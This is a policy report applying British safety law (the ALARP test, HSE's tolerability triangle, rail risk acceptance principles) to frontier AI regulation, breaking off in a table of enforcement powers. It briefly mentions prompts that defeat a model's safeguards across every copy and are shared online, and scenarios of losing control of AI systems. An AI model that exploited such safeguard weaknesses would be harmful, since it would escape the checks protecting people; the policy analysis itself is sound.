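An inspector deciding whether a project may pass a hold point needs a standard for how much safety is enough. British law requires the dutyholder to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", or SFAIRP. Regulators and engineers more often say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, a guide for the regulator's own staff, treats the two phrases as interchangeable except in formal legal documents. A company under this duty must ask what more it could do, and may stop only when the cost of the next improvement would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. It does not have to reach zero risk or any fixed level of safety.

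### The miner's widow and the 1974 Act

The test comes from a compensation claim. Mr Edwards died when a section of underground roadway collapsed on him, and his widow sued the National Coal Board, which ran Britain's nationalised mines. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been prohibitively expensive, according to *Reasonably Practicable*, a summary of workplace safety law by the Barbados Labour Department.

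The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of roadways secure. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to do so, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains. In the Court of Appeal in 1949, Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and has a defence only if the two are in "gross disproportion", meaning that the risk is trivial and the sacrifice large. The National Coal Board had not shown this, so Edwards's widow won the case.

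Parliament used the words "reasonably practicable" in the general duties of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 without defining them. HSE relies on Edwards to interpret them, although breaching these duties is a crime. SHP's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk*, a safety magazine article, points out that Edwards was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and is older than the Act.

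### The test as a rule

In symbols, a company must adopt a safety measure unless

C > F × B

where C is the cost of the measure, B is the value in money of the harm it would prevent, and F is the disproportion factor. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis F equals one, so a company would reject any measure that costs more than it saves. Under the ALARP test F is greater than one, and a company may have to pay for a measure whose costs exceed its benefits. HSE tells its staff that F should grow with the size of the initial risk. British nuclear companies and regulators have generally used a factor of ten where the risk is at the top of the range that ONR tolerates and a factor of one at the bottom, Fingleton reports.

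HSE considers it grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees, but obviously proportionate to spend the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. Between these extremes it expects judgement. It warns that no simple formula can compute what is ALARP, so the inequality can only aid the decision.

HSE inspectors seldom need to calculate whether a measure is grossly disproportionate, because in the great majority of cases they compare the company's precautions with relevant good practice. Where a technology is too new to have much good practice, as frontier AI is, the company should follow what there is and then work from first principles, comparing each further measure with the risk it would remove.

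### The tolerability triangle

The Edwards test compares the cost of a measure with its benefit, but it does not show whether people should have to bear the remaining risk. Sir Frank Layfield's 1987 report on the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE did so for nuclear power in 1988, and in 2001 it extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, which shows the levels as a triangle, widest at the top where the risk is greatest.

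| Region | Yearly risk of death, worker | Yearly risk of death, member of the public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The company must reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | The company may continue if it has made the risk ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | The company maintains its precautions, and regulators do not usually press for more |

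The limit is stricter for the public because workers choose their jobs and gain directly from them. HSE also suggests treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at once as intolerable if its chance is greater than about 1 in 5,000 a year.

The duty to reduce risk is law, while the triangle and its numbers are the regulators' policy on how to apply it. The duty still applies in the triangle's bottom region, so a company there must adopt any cheap, effective measure it finds.

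### A worked example for a chemical plant

Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 100 people. An engineer proposes a shutdown system that would halve this chance for the remaining 20 years of the plant's life. Assume preventing one death is worth £2 million, a round figure close to the one British officials use in planning roads. The figure is meant for valuing small reductions in risk spread over many people, not for deciding whether to rescue a known person.

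- The plant can expect 100 ÷ 10,000 = 0.01 deaths a year.
- The new system prevents half of these, or 0.005 deaths a year and 0.1 deaths over 20 years.
- The benefit is 0.1 × £2 million = £200,000.
- With a disproportion factor of ten, the most that the company must spend is £2 million.

The company must therefore buy the system at £1.5 million, even though this is more than seven times the benefit, but may refuse it at £3 million. Economists would also discount the later years, which lowers the figures somewhat. The calculation is useful because engineers can estimate the 1 in 10,000 figure from the failure records of valves, alarms and pumps. An error of a factor of two would move the ceiling to £1 million or £4 million, and the company would still be choosing among the same kinds of equipment.

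### The same calculation for AI

Suppose a frontier AI model could cause a catastrophe that kills a million people, and some safeguard would halve the chance of this happening. At £2 million a life, the deaths alone would represent a loss of £2 trillion. The yearly chance of the catastrophe might be anywhere from 1 in a million to 1 in 100.

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Expected deaths a year | Benefit of halving the chance, a year | Most the developer must spend a year, with a factor of ten |
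|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | £1 million | £10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | £10 million | £100 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | £100 million | £1 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | £1 billion | £10 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | £10 billion | £100 billion |

The law would require a modest team of engineers in the first row of the table and more than almost any company could pay for in the last. Every row uses the same rule, number of deaths and value of a life, so the difference comes entirely from the probability, which is unknown. If the disproportion factor also rises with the risk, from one in the first row to ten in the last, the range of required spending widens from 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold.

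The calculation can still settle some questions. A safeguard that halves the risk and costs less than £10 million a year is worth adopting in every row. For a more expensive one, a regulator can work out the probability of catastrophe above which it becomes compulsory. At £100 million a year, that probability is 1 in 100,000, so the developer would have to argue that the chance is lower. Because section 40 of the 1974 Act puts the burden of proof on the accused, a developer prosecuted under a similar law would lose if nobody could establish the probability either way. Read literally, such a law would make very costly safeguards compulsory merely because the probability is unknown. A court or regulator would probably look for a less drastic reading, but there is none in the statute.

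The developer would also have to know that the safeguard halves the risk. An engineer can calculate how often a second shutdown valve will work when the first fails, but AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how much a new monitoring system reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

Even the triangle gives odd results for a risk spread over the whole world. If the million victims could be anyone among eight billion people, a 1 in 100 yearly chance of the catastrophe exposes the average person to a risk of about 1 in 800,000 a year, just above the level HSE calls broadly acceptable. A 1 in 1,000 chance would put the average person's risk well below that level. Under HSE's guideline for large accidents, however, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an accident that killed just 50 people would be intolerable. HSE wrote its individual limits for people who work in or live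 near a particular plant. An AI regulator that borrowed the triangle would also need limits on total deaths, since limits on individual risk alone could permit a substantial chance of a million deaths.

### Whether the disproportion must be gross

The factor of ten depends on the word "gross", which comes from Edwards and does not appear in the 1974 Act. The UK Supreme Court considered the word in *Baker v Quantum Clothing Group Limited and others* (2011). Knitting workers in Derbyshire and Nottinghamshire had sued over hearing loss suffered before 1990, partly under the Factories Act 1961. The noise had been between 85 and 90 decibels. The employers won by three to two, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011).

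Lord Mance, in the majority, called the gross disproportion test "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". On this view an employer must show a disproportion between the risk and the precautions, but the disproportion "need not be gross", as Solicitors Journal's *Factory fit* summarises the ruling. The two dissenting judges disagreed mainly about whether a workplace can count as unsafe when nobody could have foreseen the danger at the time.

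Lawyers disagree about how much this changed. Fingleton reports that some consider Lord Mance's comment binding and others do not. The earlier cases are also inconsistent, since some required only that the cost be disproportionate, not grossly disproportionate. Baker, like Edwards, was a civil claim under a different Act. When HSE updated its guide in 2023, twelve years after the judgment, it still told inspectors to apply gross disproportion.

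If any disproportion is enough, the most that the company must spend at the chemical plant falls from £2 million towards £200,000. This dispute matters much less for AI, because removing the factor of ten divides every ceiling in the last column by ten, while uncertainty about the probability changes the ceiling by a factor of ten thousand.

### The complaint that ALARP became a ratchet

Fingleton's taskforce accepts that ALARP can work very well but argues that the nuclear industry and its regulators now apply it too strictly, concentrating on "as low as" and neglecting "reasonably practicable". Each improvement then becomes the minimum for the next plant, even if the gain in safety is negligible.

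The taskforce's clearest example is a target for radiation doses to people outside a nuclear site. ONR started from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and used the standard assumption that each sievert adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, however small the dose. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year. The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures, and a transatlantic flight adds about 0.08. The legal limit for public exposure is 1 millisievert a year.

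ONR intends the target to mark the point where inspectors stop asking for further risk reduction, but Fingleton finds that companies and inspectors treat it as a level to reach. ONR also lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. As a result, companies that had reduced their doses made the target stricter for everyone.

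Two further examples come from ONR's assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE wanted to build in Britain. The company added expensive air filters that cut emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. Some inspectors questioned the position of the used fuel pool, citing a limit on lifting heights at Sizewell B as good practice, although the two designs were fundamentally different. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

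Fingleton proposes three changes:

- The government, rather than the regulators, should define which nuclear risks are tolerable. ONR should normally treat a risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as already ALARP.
- Regulators should review their numerical targets and stop companies from reading guidance on good practice as a set of rules.
- New legislation should replace gross disproportion with plain proportionality. A court would consider the hazard, its likelihood, the number of people it could harm, and the cost, time and difficulty of the measure. It would also ask whether the measure might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place.

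The third proposal came from outside the taskforce. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, writes that it is the same in substance as a test that his law firm, Burges Salmon, had submitted. The proposal may still be right, but the firm had argued for one side of an unsettled legal question.

HSE already rejects the ratchet in its guide, which lists as a fallacy the belief that ALARP means raising standards continually. HSE also tells staff that a few employers' high standards do not become a legal requirement for the rest, and that controls may be relaxed if a hazard turns out to be less dangerous than thought. The examples therefore seem to show people misapplying the test more than a fault in the test. Fingleton describes how the Atomic Weapons Establishment, under the present law, successfully argued for less demanding earthquake controls on a new facility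 and saved about £94 million and nine months.

### Objections and the slow reform of 2026

Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone, of the University of Sussex, object in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the taskforce declares the current treatment of nuclear risk excessive without giving readers evidence they can check. They add that it hardly discusses the risk of rare but very severe accidents and takes the value of nuclear power as given. Fingleton acknowledges that his report does not cite the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. His best examples concern tiny doses in normal operation, where adding filters achieves almost nothing. They are weaker evidence about precautions against a major accident, where the estimates are less certain and a margin for error is more valuable. A disproportion factor provides such a margin, and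 AI catastrophes resemble major accidents much more than they resemble routine doses.

Changing the meaning of a phrase in the 1974 Act could also affect every other industry. At a meeting with campaign groups in May 2026, officials conceded that proportionality had no current definition and said they were studying the effect on other sectors, according to the minutes in the government energy department's *NGO Forum* (DESNZ, 2026).

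The UK government accepted Fingleton's recommendations in principle in November 2025. That month it also published guidance for the nuclear industry. *Ways of Working* (2025) reminds companies and inspectors that the law does not require them to minimise risk at any cost. It says they should agree at an early stage when "enough evidence is enough", and that they may rely on estimates and judgement where the risk is small.

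The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) set out the detailed plan in March 2026. An expert panel would report on tolerable nuclear risk by June. The government would consult over the summer on a legal definition and hoped to finish any changes by the end of the year. It ruled out changing the legal dose limits, the assumption about small doses, or HSE's triangle. The plan was ambiguous on the disputed word, because the government promised in one passage to define gross disproportion in law and in another to clarify the meaning of proportionality. A definition of gross disproportion could keep the weighting in favour of safety, which Fingleton's test would drop.

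*Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported on 30 September that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations, and that the definitions of risk were more than 90 days late. ONR meanwhile consulted from 27 July to 18 September on its Safety Assessment Principles, which contain the numerical targets, and expects to publish the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, nuclear-news, 2026). Companies and the public therefore had to comment without the definitions that the targets are supposed to follow.

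The regulators have moved faster on their own guidance. ONR has revised its safety case guidance to encourage clearer and more proportionate arguments (World Nuclear News, *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms*, 2026). In September, it also issued a new policy stressing that relevant good practice is a regulator's concept which the law does not prescribe. In November, the government still aimed to complete the whole programme by the end of 2027, though delays remained a concern (Bradstock, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*, 2026).

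A US proposal of July 2026 would go further and drop ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable"), a related principle in US nuclear rules. Nuclear Engineering International notes that a paper from Idaho National Laboratory makes the same complaint as Fingleton, that the principle has pushed precautions far beyond what is reasonable. Both countries are now trying to loosen these tests for nuclear power, so ALARP is not a settled model for AI.

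### What the test would require of an AI developer

A developer could remove the risk of a release by cancelling it, and would want to know whether the law counts cancellation as a safety measure. HSE tells its staff that some risk has to be accepted because the only way to eliminate it entirely is to stop the activity. Inspectors generally take the activity as given and ask how the company could make it safer. The pressure to stop comes when a risk is at the top of the triangle. If a nuclear plant exceeds ONR's upper level for a risk, ONR considers shutting it down or restricting its work.

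An AI law that copied only the duty to reduce risk, with no upper limit on risk, would therefore let a developer comply by taking every reasonably practicable precaution, even if the remaining risk was enormous. The regulator would have little basis for refusing the release. Advocates who want a regulator to be able to block dangerous models need the upper limit as well as the ALARP duty.

Smaller steps, such as a delay or a release to a few trusted customers, fit the test more easily. Edwards counts time and money as sacrifice, so the developer could include the cost of a delay in the calculation. With a disproportion factor of ten, a delay that cost £1 billion and halved the chance of the million-death catastrophe for a year would be compulsory if the yearly chance were above 1 in 10,000.

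A developer might add that the delay would deprive patients of new medicines or slow the economy. Fingleton notes that ALARP does not explicitly include benefits to society, although regulators have sometimes stretched "trouble" to cover them when judging whether a nuclear plant should keep running. His proposed test would count such benefits under its question about desirable activities. For nuclear power, the government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and growth. Either change would favour release if applied to AI, because the claimed benefits of a powerful model are almost as hard to estimate as its risks and much easier to advertise.

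Developers often argue that a pause is pointless, or even harmful, if a less careful rival will release a similar model anyway. Under the government's nuclear guidance, only the risk and sacrifice of the dutyholder's own business are relevant to whether it has complied with ALARP. A developer could therefore probably count the income it would lose to the rival as a sacrifice, but it could not count the danger from the rival's model, which is someone else's risk.

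The same guidance lets ONR consider some wider factors, including risks across several companies, when it makes its overall decision. An AI regulator could likewise consider the argument about rivals when deciding whether to permit a release, without accepting it as a defence for weak safeguards. It would need to be careful, because every developer can make this argument about its rivals.

Fingleton describes a similar problem within the nuclear industry. For example, a delay to safety work at a dockyard can affect the safety of submarines at sea, and nobody is responsible for the total risk. The government's answer is to make the Ministry of Defence and the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority responsible for the overall risk in their own sectors. No public body has such authority over competing AI companies, and a national regulator could at best gain it over the companies it can regulate.

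### What would count as good practice

Good practice settles most decisions in other industries, so it would probably matter more to AI developers than any calculation. Candidates include testing for dangerous capabilities before release, isolating models during those tests, protecting the weights from theft, and inviting outside testers. However widely these are used, they would meet HSE's definition of good practice only if a regulator had judged, after discussion with companies, unions and specialists, that they satisfy the law. Britain has no AI regulator in a position to make that judgement.

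Under HSE's approach, a precaution taken by one developer would not bind the others. For example, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research would not become a legal minimum just because Anthropic adopted it, and Anthropic could later drop it. Developers could therefore try new precautions without making them obligatory. However, the standard of good practice would not rise automatically when the most careful company improved.

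Baker, by contrast, shows the danger of relying on an official standard. The majority accepted that ordinary employers could rely for many years on an official 1972 code of practice, which concentrated on noise above 90 decibels. Workers who lost hearing at lower levels had no remedy against employers who had followed the code. An official standard for testing AI models might likewise protect developers after researchers had discovered its weaknesses. This would happen sooner if the technology changed faster, so a regulator would have to review its standards often and say in advance that compliance protects developers only until a set date.

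Some ratcheting may be desirable for AI. Fingleton objects to stricter demands on reactors whose risks have not increased, but an AI developer that releases a more capable model each year may be increasing the risk. HSE's guide supports stronger controls when evidence shows that a hazard is greater than people thought. It would also support relaxing a safeguard that turned out to be unnecessary, and developers would need to see that happen to trust the process.

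### Fixed limits as an alternative

The hypothetical AI safety case by Buhl and colleagues requires the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people to be below 1 in 10 million. A fixed limit like this is simpler to announce than ALARP, applies equally to rich and poor companies, and needs no price for a human life. A developer also cannot escape it by showing that safety is expensive. But a developer that meets the limit can ignore a cheap improvement that ALARP would require.

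Buhl and colleagues' limit is stricter than HSE's guideline for large accidents. If the highest tolerable chance falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, HSE's 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths becomes 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths, and their limit is 100 times lower. However, HSE's guideline marks where a risk becomes intolerable, while theirs marks where a model is safe enough. In HSE's triangle, the upper limit for the public is also 100 times the broadly acceptable level. Their figure is therefore roughly what HSE's approach would give as a broadly acceptable risk of 1,000 deaths, although HSE has not published one.

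At that level the ALARP duty would add very little. An event with 1,000 deaths and a yearly chance of 1 in 10 million represents an expected loss of £200 a year. Even with a factor of ten, a developer would have to spend at most £2,000 a year to remove the risk. For an event with a million deaths at the same probability, the maximum would be £2 million a year. Almost all the difficulty lies in showing that a model meets the fixed limit, which requires the same probability that is missing from the ALARP calculation.

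A limit for each model also does not limit the total risk. If 50 models each just met it, and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one caused such an event would be about 1 in 200,000 a year. A regulator could divide a national limit among developers, but it would have to decide how much risk each company may create, and whether a new company must wait for an existing one to leave.

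ONR combines the two approaches by setting an upper level of risk and a lower objective, with a duty to keep reducing risk in between. An AI law could do the same, but until someone can estimate the probabilities, its regulator would have to rely mainly on good practice and qualitative judgement. HSE accepts qualitative judgement when a measure is cheap and clearly effective, or very expensive and of little use.

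## Rail risk acceptance principles applied to AI

Rail law lets a company show that a hazard is under control without calculating its probability, which is the calculation AI developers find hardest. The company can follow a recognised standard, or show that its new system is at least as safe as a similar one already in use. Otherwise it has to estimate the risk. These three options are the risk acceptance principles of the common safety method for risk evaluation and assessment, a procedure for making changes to a railway. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out the procedure, and Britain kept an amended version for its main lines after leaving the EU. An update is expected, and RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024), written for the British rail industry, is due for review once it appears.

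Nobody seems to have published an account of how the three rail principles would apply to frontier AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with one sentence comparing the way AI developers measure risk with GAMAB, a European transport principle under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Buhl and colleagues cite railways only as one of several industries that use safety cases. Applying the rail method to an AI model is therefore a hypothetical exercise, and its results should not be attributed to any advocate of the approach.

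### From a proposed change to a list of hazards

Suppose the company that manages a railway's track wants to install a new type of electronic axle counter. The device counts the wheels that enter and leave a stretch of track, so that the signalling system knows whether a train is still there. The company must first decide whether the change affects safety and, if so, whether it is significant. The regulation gives six criteria:

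- how bad the worst credible failure would be
- how new the technology is to the industry or the company
- how complex the change is
- how hard it would be to monitor
- how hard it would be to reverse
- whether it becomes significant when added to other recent small changes, a test known as additionality

If a company judges a change insignificant, it records why and follows its ordinary safety procedures. It may not split a significant change into smaller ones to avoid the full method, according to the rail regulator's guidance, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (Office of Rail and Road, 2024).

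A new frontier model would be significant on almost every criterion. Additionality would matter more for later updates, because it would require a developer to consider each update together with all the others since its last full assessment. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a paper on handling problems after release, warns that incremental updates may be risky if developers do not assess them first. Under the rail rule, however, the company proposing a change decides whether it is significant. The independent assessor is not allowed to question that decision, although the regulator may check how the company reached it.

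If the change is significant, the company defines the system's purpose, functions, boundaries, surroundings and existing safety measures, along with the assumptions behind the analysis. This is manageable for an axle counter but much harder for a general-purpose model. A railway manufacturer unsure where its product will be used can assume the most likely setting and record that assumption. The railway company that installs the product must then check the assumption and assess the installation as a new change. An AI developer could record its assumptions for business customers in the same way.

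Next, the company lists all reasonably foreseeable hazards and records who will control each one. It can set aside hazards whose risk is negligible. The regulator's examples are a meteorite strike, which is extremely unlikely, and a paper cut, which does little harm. The company must check that the combined risk of the hazards it sets aside does not exceed a defined share of the total risk. This rule would be useful for AI, where a developer might dismiss hundreds of unlikely misuses one at a time.

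The most serious hazard of the axle counter is that it reports a stretch of track as clear while a train is still on it. The signals could then let a second train in.

### Who checks the work

An independent assessment body examines how the company applied the method and the results. The company appoints this body and can use its own staff, provided they report to different managers, did not help develop the safety measures and are free from commercial pressure. The assessor may not tell the company which of the three principles to use. The company may reject the assessor's conclusions if it records its reasons. After the assessment, the company signs a declaration that it has controlled every identified hazard to an acceptable level.

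Some changes, such as introducing certain new trains, also need the regulator's authorisation. The regulator must accept the company's declaration unless the regulator can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. This is almost the reverse of nuclear licensing, under which ONR could keep the Hunterston reactor shut without proving it was dangerous. An AI regulator with only the rail regulator's power would find it hard to stop a model whose dangers were uncertain.

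### Codes of practice

The company could control the axle counter's hazard by following a code of practice, a written set of rules for managing particular hazards. The code must be widely recognised in the rail industry, relevant to the hazard and available to the assessor. Suppose a signalling standard explains how to design and test axle counters so that they do not report occupied track as clear. If the standard covers the conditions on this line and the company follows it, the risk is legally acceptable and needs no further analysis. If the company departs from the standard, it must show that its alternative is at least as safe. It can also use a standard from another industry, such as aviation, if it convinces the assessor that the standard works on a railway.

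Few AI documents would qualify. Ziosi and colleagues note that the main international standards for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, primarily address systems built for particular tasks. The objectives in ISO/IEC 42001 include accountability, transparency and having enough expertise. A developer could meet all three and still have no measure that stops its model from helping with a cyberattack.

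Developers' own safety frameworks deal more directly with such hazards, but each company writes its own and can rewrite it. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, describes a threshold that originally covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially. The later version covers only a model that "has been used" in this way, so a model could cross the threshold only after the acceleration had happened. An assessor could not rely on a framework as a code if the company being assessed could loosen it.

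The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has published a report on how its members choose risks and set thresholds. It leaves methods for evaluating specific risks and building safeguards to separate technical reports. Those reports would be better candidates for codes of practice, if people outside the member companies came to accept them.

Suitable standards may already exist for some hazards. Model weights are computer files, and thieves would probably try to steal them by methods that security engineers know well, so a developer might use an established computer-security standard to address theft. The rail method would allow this because it deals with hazards one at a time. The AI industry would not have to wait for a single standard covering everything a model might do. But as with the noise code in the Baker case, an inadequate standard could excuse a developer from looking for a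 problem it would otherwise have found.

### Reference systems

The company could instead compare the new axle counter with an older one, called the reference system. The older device must have proved acceptably safe in use and still be good enough to win approval today. It must also have similar functions and connections to other equipment, and work in similar conditions. If it meets these requirements and the new device is at least as safe, the law treats the risks the older device covers as acceptable for the new one. If the new axle counter sends its data over a wireless network and the old one used a cable, the comparison does not cover interference with the wireless signal. The company has to control that hazard in another way.

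The Office of Rail and Road expects more than an accident-free record from a company that claims a device is "proven in use". The company should know how many of the devices are in service, for how many hours, and how often they have failed dangerously. Even then, the regulator considers service history alone unlikely to prove that a highly reliable device is safe enough, because dangerous failures should be very rare. The company also needs evidence of sound engineering, such as backup components and careful quality control.

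An earlier AI model could therefore serve as a reference only for hazards that it shares with the new one. If the new model can plan and carry out a cyberattack and the old one could not, the old model's record provides no evidence about that hazard. The developer would need a code of practice, another reference system or an explicit estimate of the risk.

New abilities can also worsen a hazard that an old and a new model share. Suppose both models refuse 99% of requests for help with breaking into computer networks, but for the other 1%, the old model gives useless advice and the new one gives expert help. The new model is more dangerous, so a developer would have to compare the likely harm from the two models as well as their scores on a safety test.

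A developer would also have to show that the old model was acceptably safe. It knows how much people use the model, but may never learn that someone used the model's answers to commit a crime. A year without a known disaster would therefore be weak evidence of safety by the railway's standard.

The comparison is more convincing when an AI system takes over a defined job. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging such a system against the process it replaces, even where nobody can establish the right answers. For example, an insurer could compare an AI system for sorting claims with its existing procedure. Chen and colleagues note that people often consider long-standing systems safe by convention. Rail law would not accept convention as proof of safety, so the insurer would first have to examine its old procedure.

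### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

AI developers often use a looser comparison called marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to some baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and easier to estimate than absolute (total) risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a downloadable model adds little marginal risk if it only repeats what cheap, accessible tools can already do. It would reserve the most intensive checks for downloadable models that surpass the best closed ones, but it acknowledges that a comparison at release does not show how much harm the model could cause later.

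A railway reference system must be acceptably safe, but an existing AI model can serve as a baseline whether or not it is safe. GovAI reports that some companies' safety frameworks let them weaken their precautions if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The competitor's model may well reduce the additional harm the company can do, but it would not qualify as a reference system under rail law unless someone had shown that it was safe.

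Rail law also requires the new system to be *at least* as safe as the reference. A marginal-risk assessment can find an increase in risk and still call it small enough to accept. If each release increases the risk by a fraction g over the previous one, then after n releases the risk is (1 + g)ⁿ times the original:

| Increase per release | Risk after 12 releases | Risk after 24 releases |
|---|---|---|
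| 2% | 1.3 times the original | 1.6 times the original |
| 5% | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 10% | 3.1 times | 9.8 times |

If a rule allowed each model to be up to 10% riskier than the one before, a developer that released a model every month could increase the risk almost tenfold in two years. Even a rule against any increase could fail in this way if tests could not detect a difference of 10%. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also warns that using existing models as the baseline could make total risk grow exponentially. It describes comparing each open-weight release with the last as a "slippery slope".

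A fixed baseline would make the growth visible. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers do not consistently specify which they use. If no model were allowed to exceed the risk of a fixed baseline by more than 10%, a developer could use up the whole allowance with one release and would then have to hold the risk steady.

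A developer's marginal risk can also look small because other developers are dangerous. In the discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post attacking the concept, one participant imagines three developers, each with an independent 80% chance. If that is the chance of causing a catastrophe, their combined chance is 99.2%, and removing one developer reduces it only to 96%. Each developer could truthfully say that it added about 3 percentage points. The railway's condition that the reference must be acceptable would rule out this defence, because nobody would accept a reference with a 96% chance of catastrophe.

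### Explicit risk estimation

If no code or reference system covers the axle counter's hazard, the company must estimate, in numbers or in words, how often the device would show occupied track as clear and how much harm would follow. In Britain the company must then reduce the risk so far as is reasonably practicable.

A 2015 amendment added two design targets for failures of electronic systems. If a failure could lead directly (without any further failure) to an accident that kills many people, the company need not reduce the risk further once it has shown that the failure happens no more than once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the target is once in 10 million hours. The target can be less demanding if something outside the device, such as a separate system that stops the train, provides the same level of safety.

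The axle counter would probably have to meet the target of one in a billion, because a collision could kill many passengers. Testing could hardly prove this. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence requires about three billion hours without a failure, which would take one device more than 340,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate from the known failure rates of components and the design of the backups. They must also control systematic faults, which are mistakes in design or manufacture that cause the same failure whenever certain conditions recur. Calculations based on component failure rates can't predict these mistakes, so the regulation requires suitable quality and safety processes as well as the numerical target.

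Ziosi and colleagues point out that aviation uses the same figure, one in a billion per flight-hour, for failures that would prevent a safe landing. AI developers instead rely mostly on the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. These thresholds show that harm is possible but not how often it would happen.

Some researchers are trying to quantify AI risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into parts and uses historical frequencies, incident reports and expert advice to estimate a baseline, which is what each part would look like without language models. It then estimates how much the models add. This could work for cybercrime, which has a long record of incidents. The paper notes that the approach applies differently to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system, because those scenarios have no such baseline.

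The rail regulation also requires that minor changes in the assumptions not significantly change the safety requirements. An estimate of catastrophic AI risk would probably fail this test, because it depends on the same unknown probability as the ALARP calculation.

The targets suit AI badly in two further ways. They apply to failures of a function, but a model that helps a criminal write malicious software may be doing what the user asked. The stricter target is also the same for any accident with many deaths, whether a train collision or the loss of a whole city. Feakins and colleagues describe the opposite problem with multiplying probability by severity. If the harm is human extinction, the severity seems infinite, so even a negligible probability looks unacceptable. An AI regulator would need several classes of catastrophe, with stricter targets for the larger ones.

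### One failure a day

A rate per hour also means little without the number of hours. Suppose a railway runs 10,000 axle counters continuously, and a billion people each use an AI model for an hour a day.

| | 10,000 axle counters | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Operating hours a year | 87.6 million | 365 billion |
| Failures at 1 in 10 million hours | About 9 a year | 100 a day |
| Failures at 1 in a billion hours | One in about 11 years | One a day |

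The AI model would need to fail only about once in 4 trillion hours to fail as rarely as all the axle counters together. Not every failure would cause a catastrophe. For example, there may be no second train nearby when an axle counter wrongly reports a clear track. But even if only one in a thousand of the AI model's failures caused a catastrophe, a catastrophe would happen about every three years.

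Heavy use makes failure rates easier to measure. The AI model would accumulate three billion hours of use in three days, far sooner than any railway device. But the developer would get this evidence only after release, and only if it noticed the failures.

An AI regulator would also have to decide what counts as an operating hour. A user may spend an hour reading answers that the model produced in a minute, while an automated agent may run thousands of copies at once. A developer could make its failure rate look lower by counting idle time. The regulator could avoid this by limiting the expected number of serious failures per year across all copies of a model. The rail targets cannot serve as such a limit, because the regulation forbids using them as targets for a whole railway.

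Even a limit on the yearly total could give false comfort, because an AI model's failures are not independent. A model that averages one serious failure a day could go almost a year without any and then have 365 in an afternoon. Every copy has the same weights, so a prompt that defeats one copy's safeguards will probably defeat them all. This closely matches the railway's definition of a systematic failure, except that people on the internet search for such weaknesses and share them.

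## Enforcement powers behind the regimes and what exists for AI

A limit on an AI model's failures binds the developer only if someone can enforce it. British safety regulators' enforcement powers range from demanding documents to prosecuting directors. Most of these powers come from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and apply to bakeries as well as reactors. The nuclear, offshore and rail regimes also let regulators prevent an operation from starting.

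### The powers and their use

| Power | Source in law | A real use |
|---|---|---|
| Enter premises, seize articles, demand records and answers | 1974 Act, sections 20 and 25 | HSE inspectors examined Chevron's Captain oil platform in April 2013 |
| Improvement notice | 1974 Act, section 21 | In November 2012 ONR ordered the Atomic Weapons Establishment to deal with corroded structural steel at Aldermaston |
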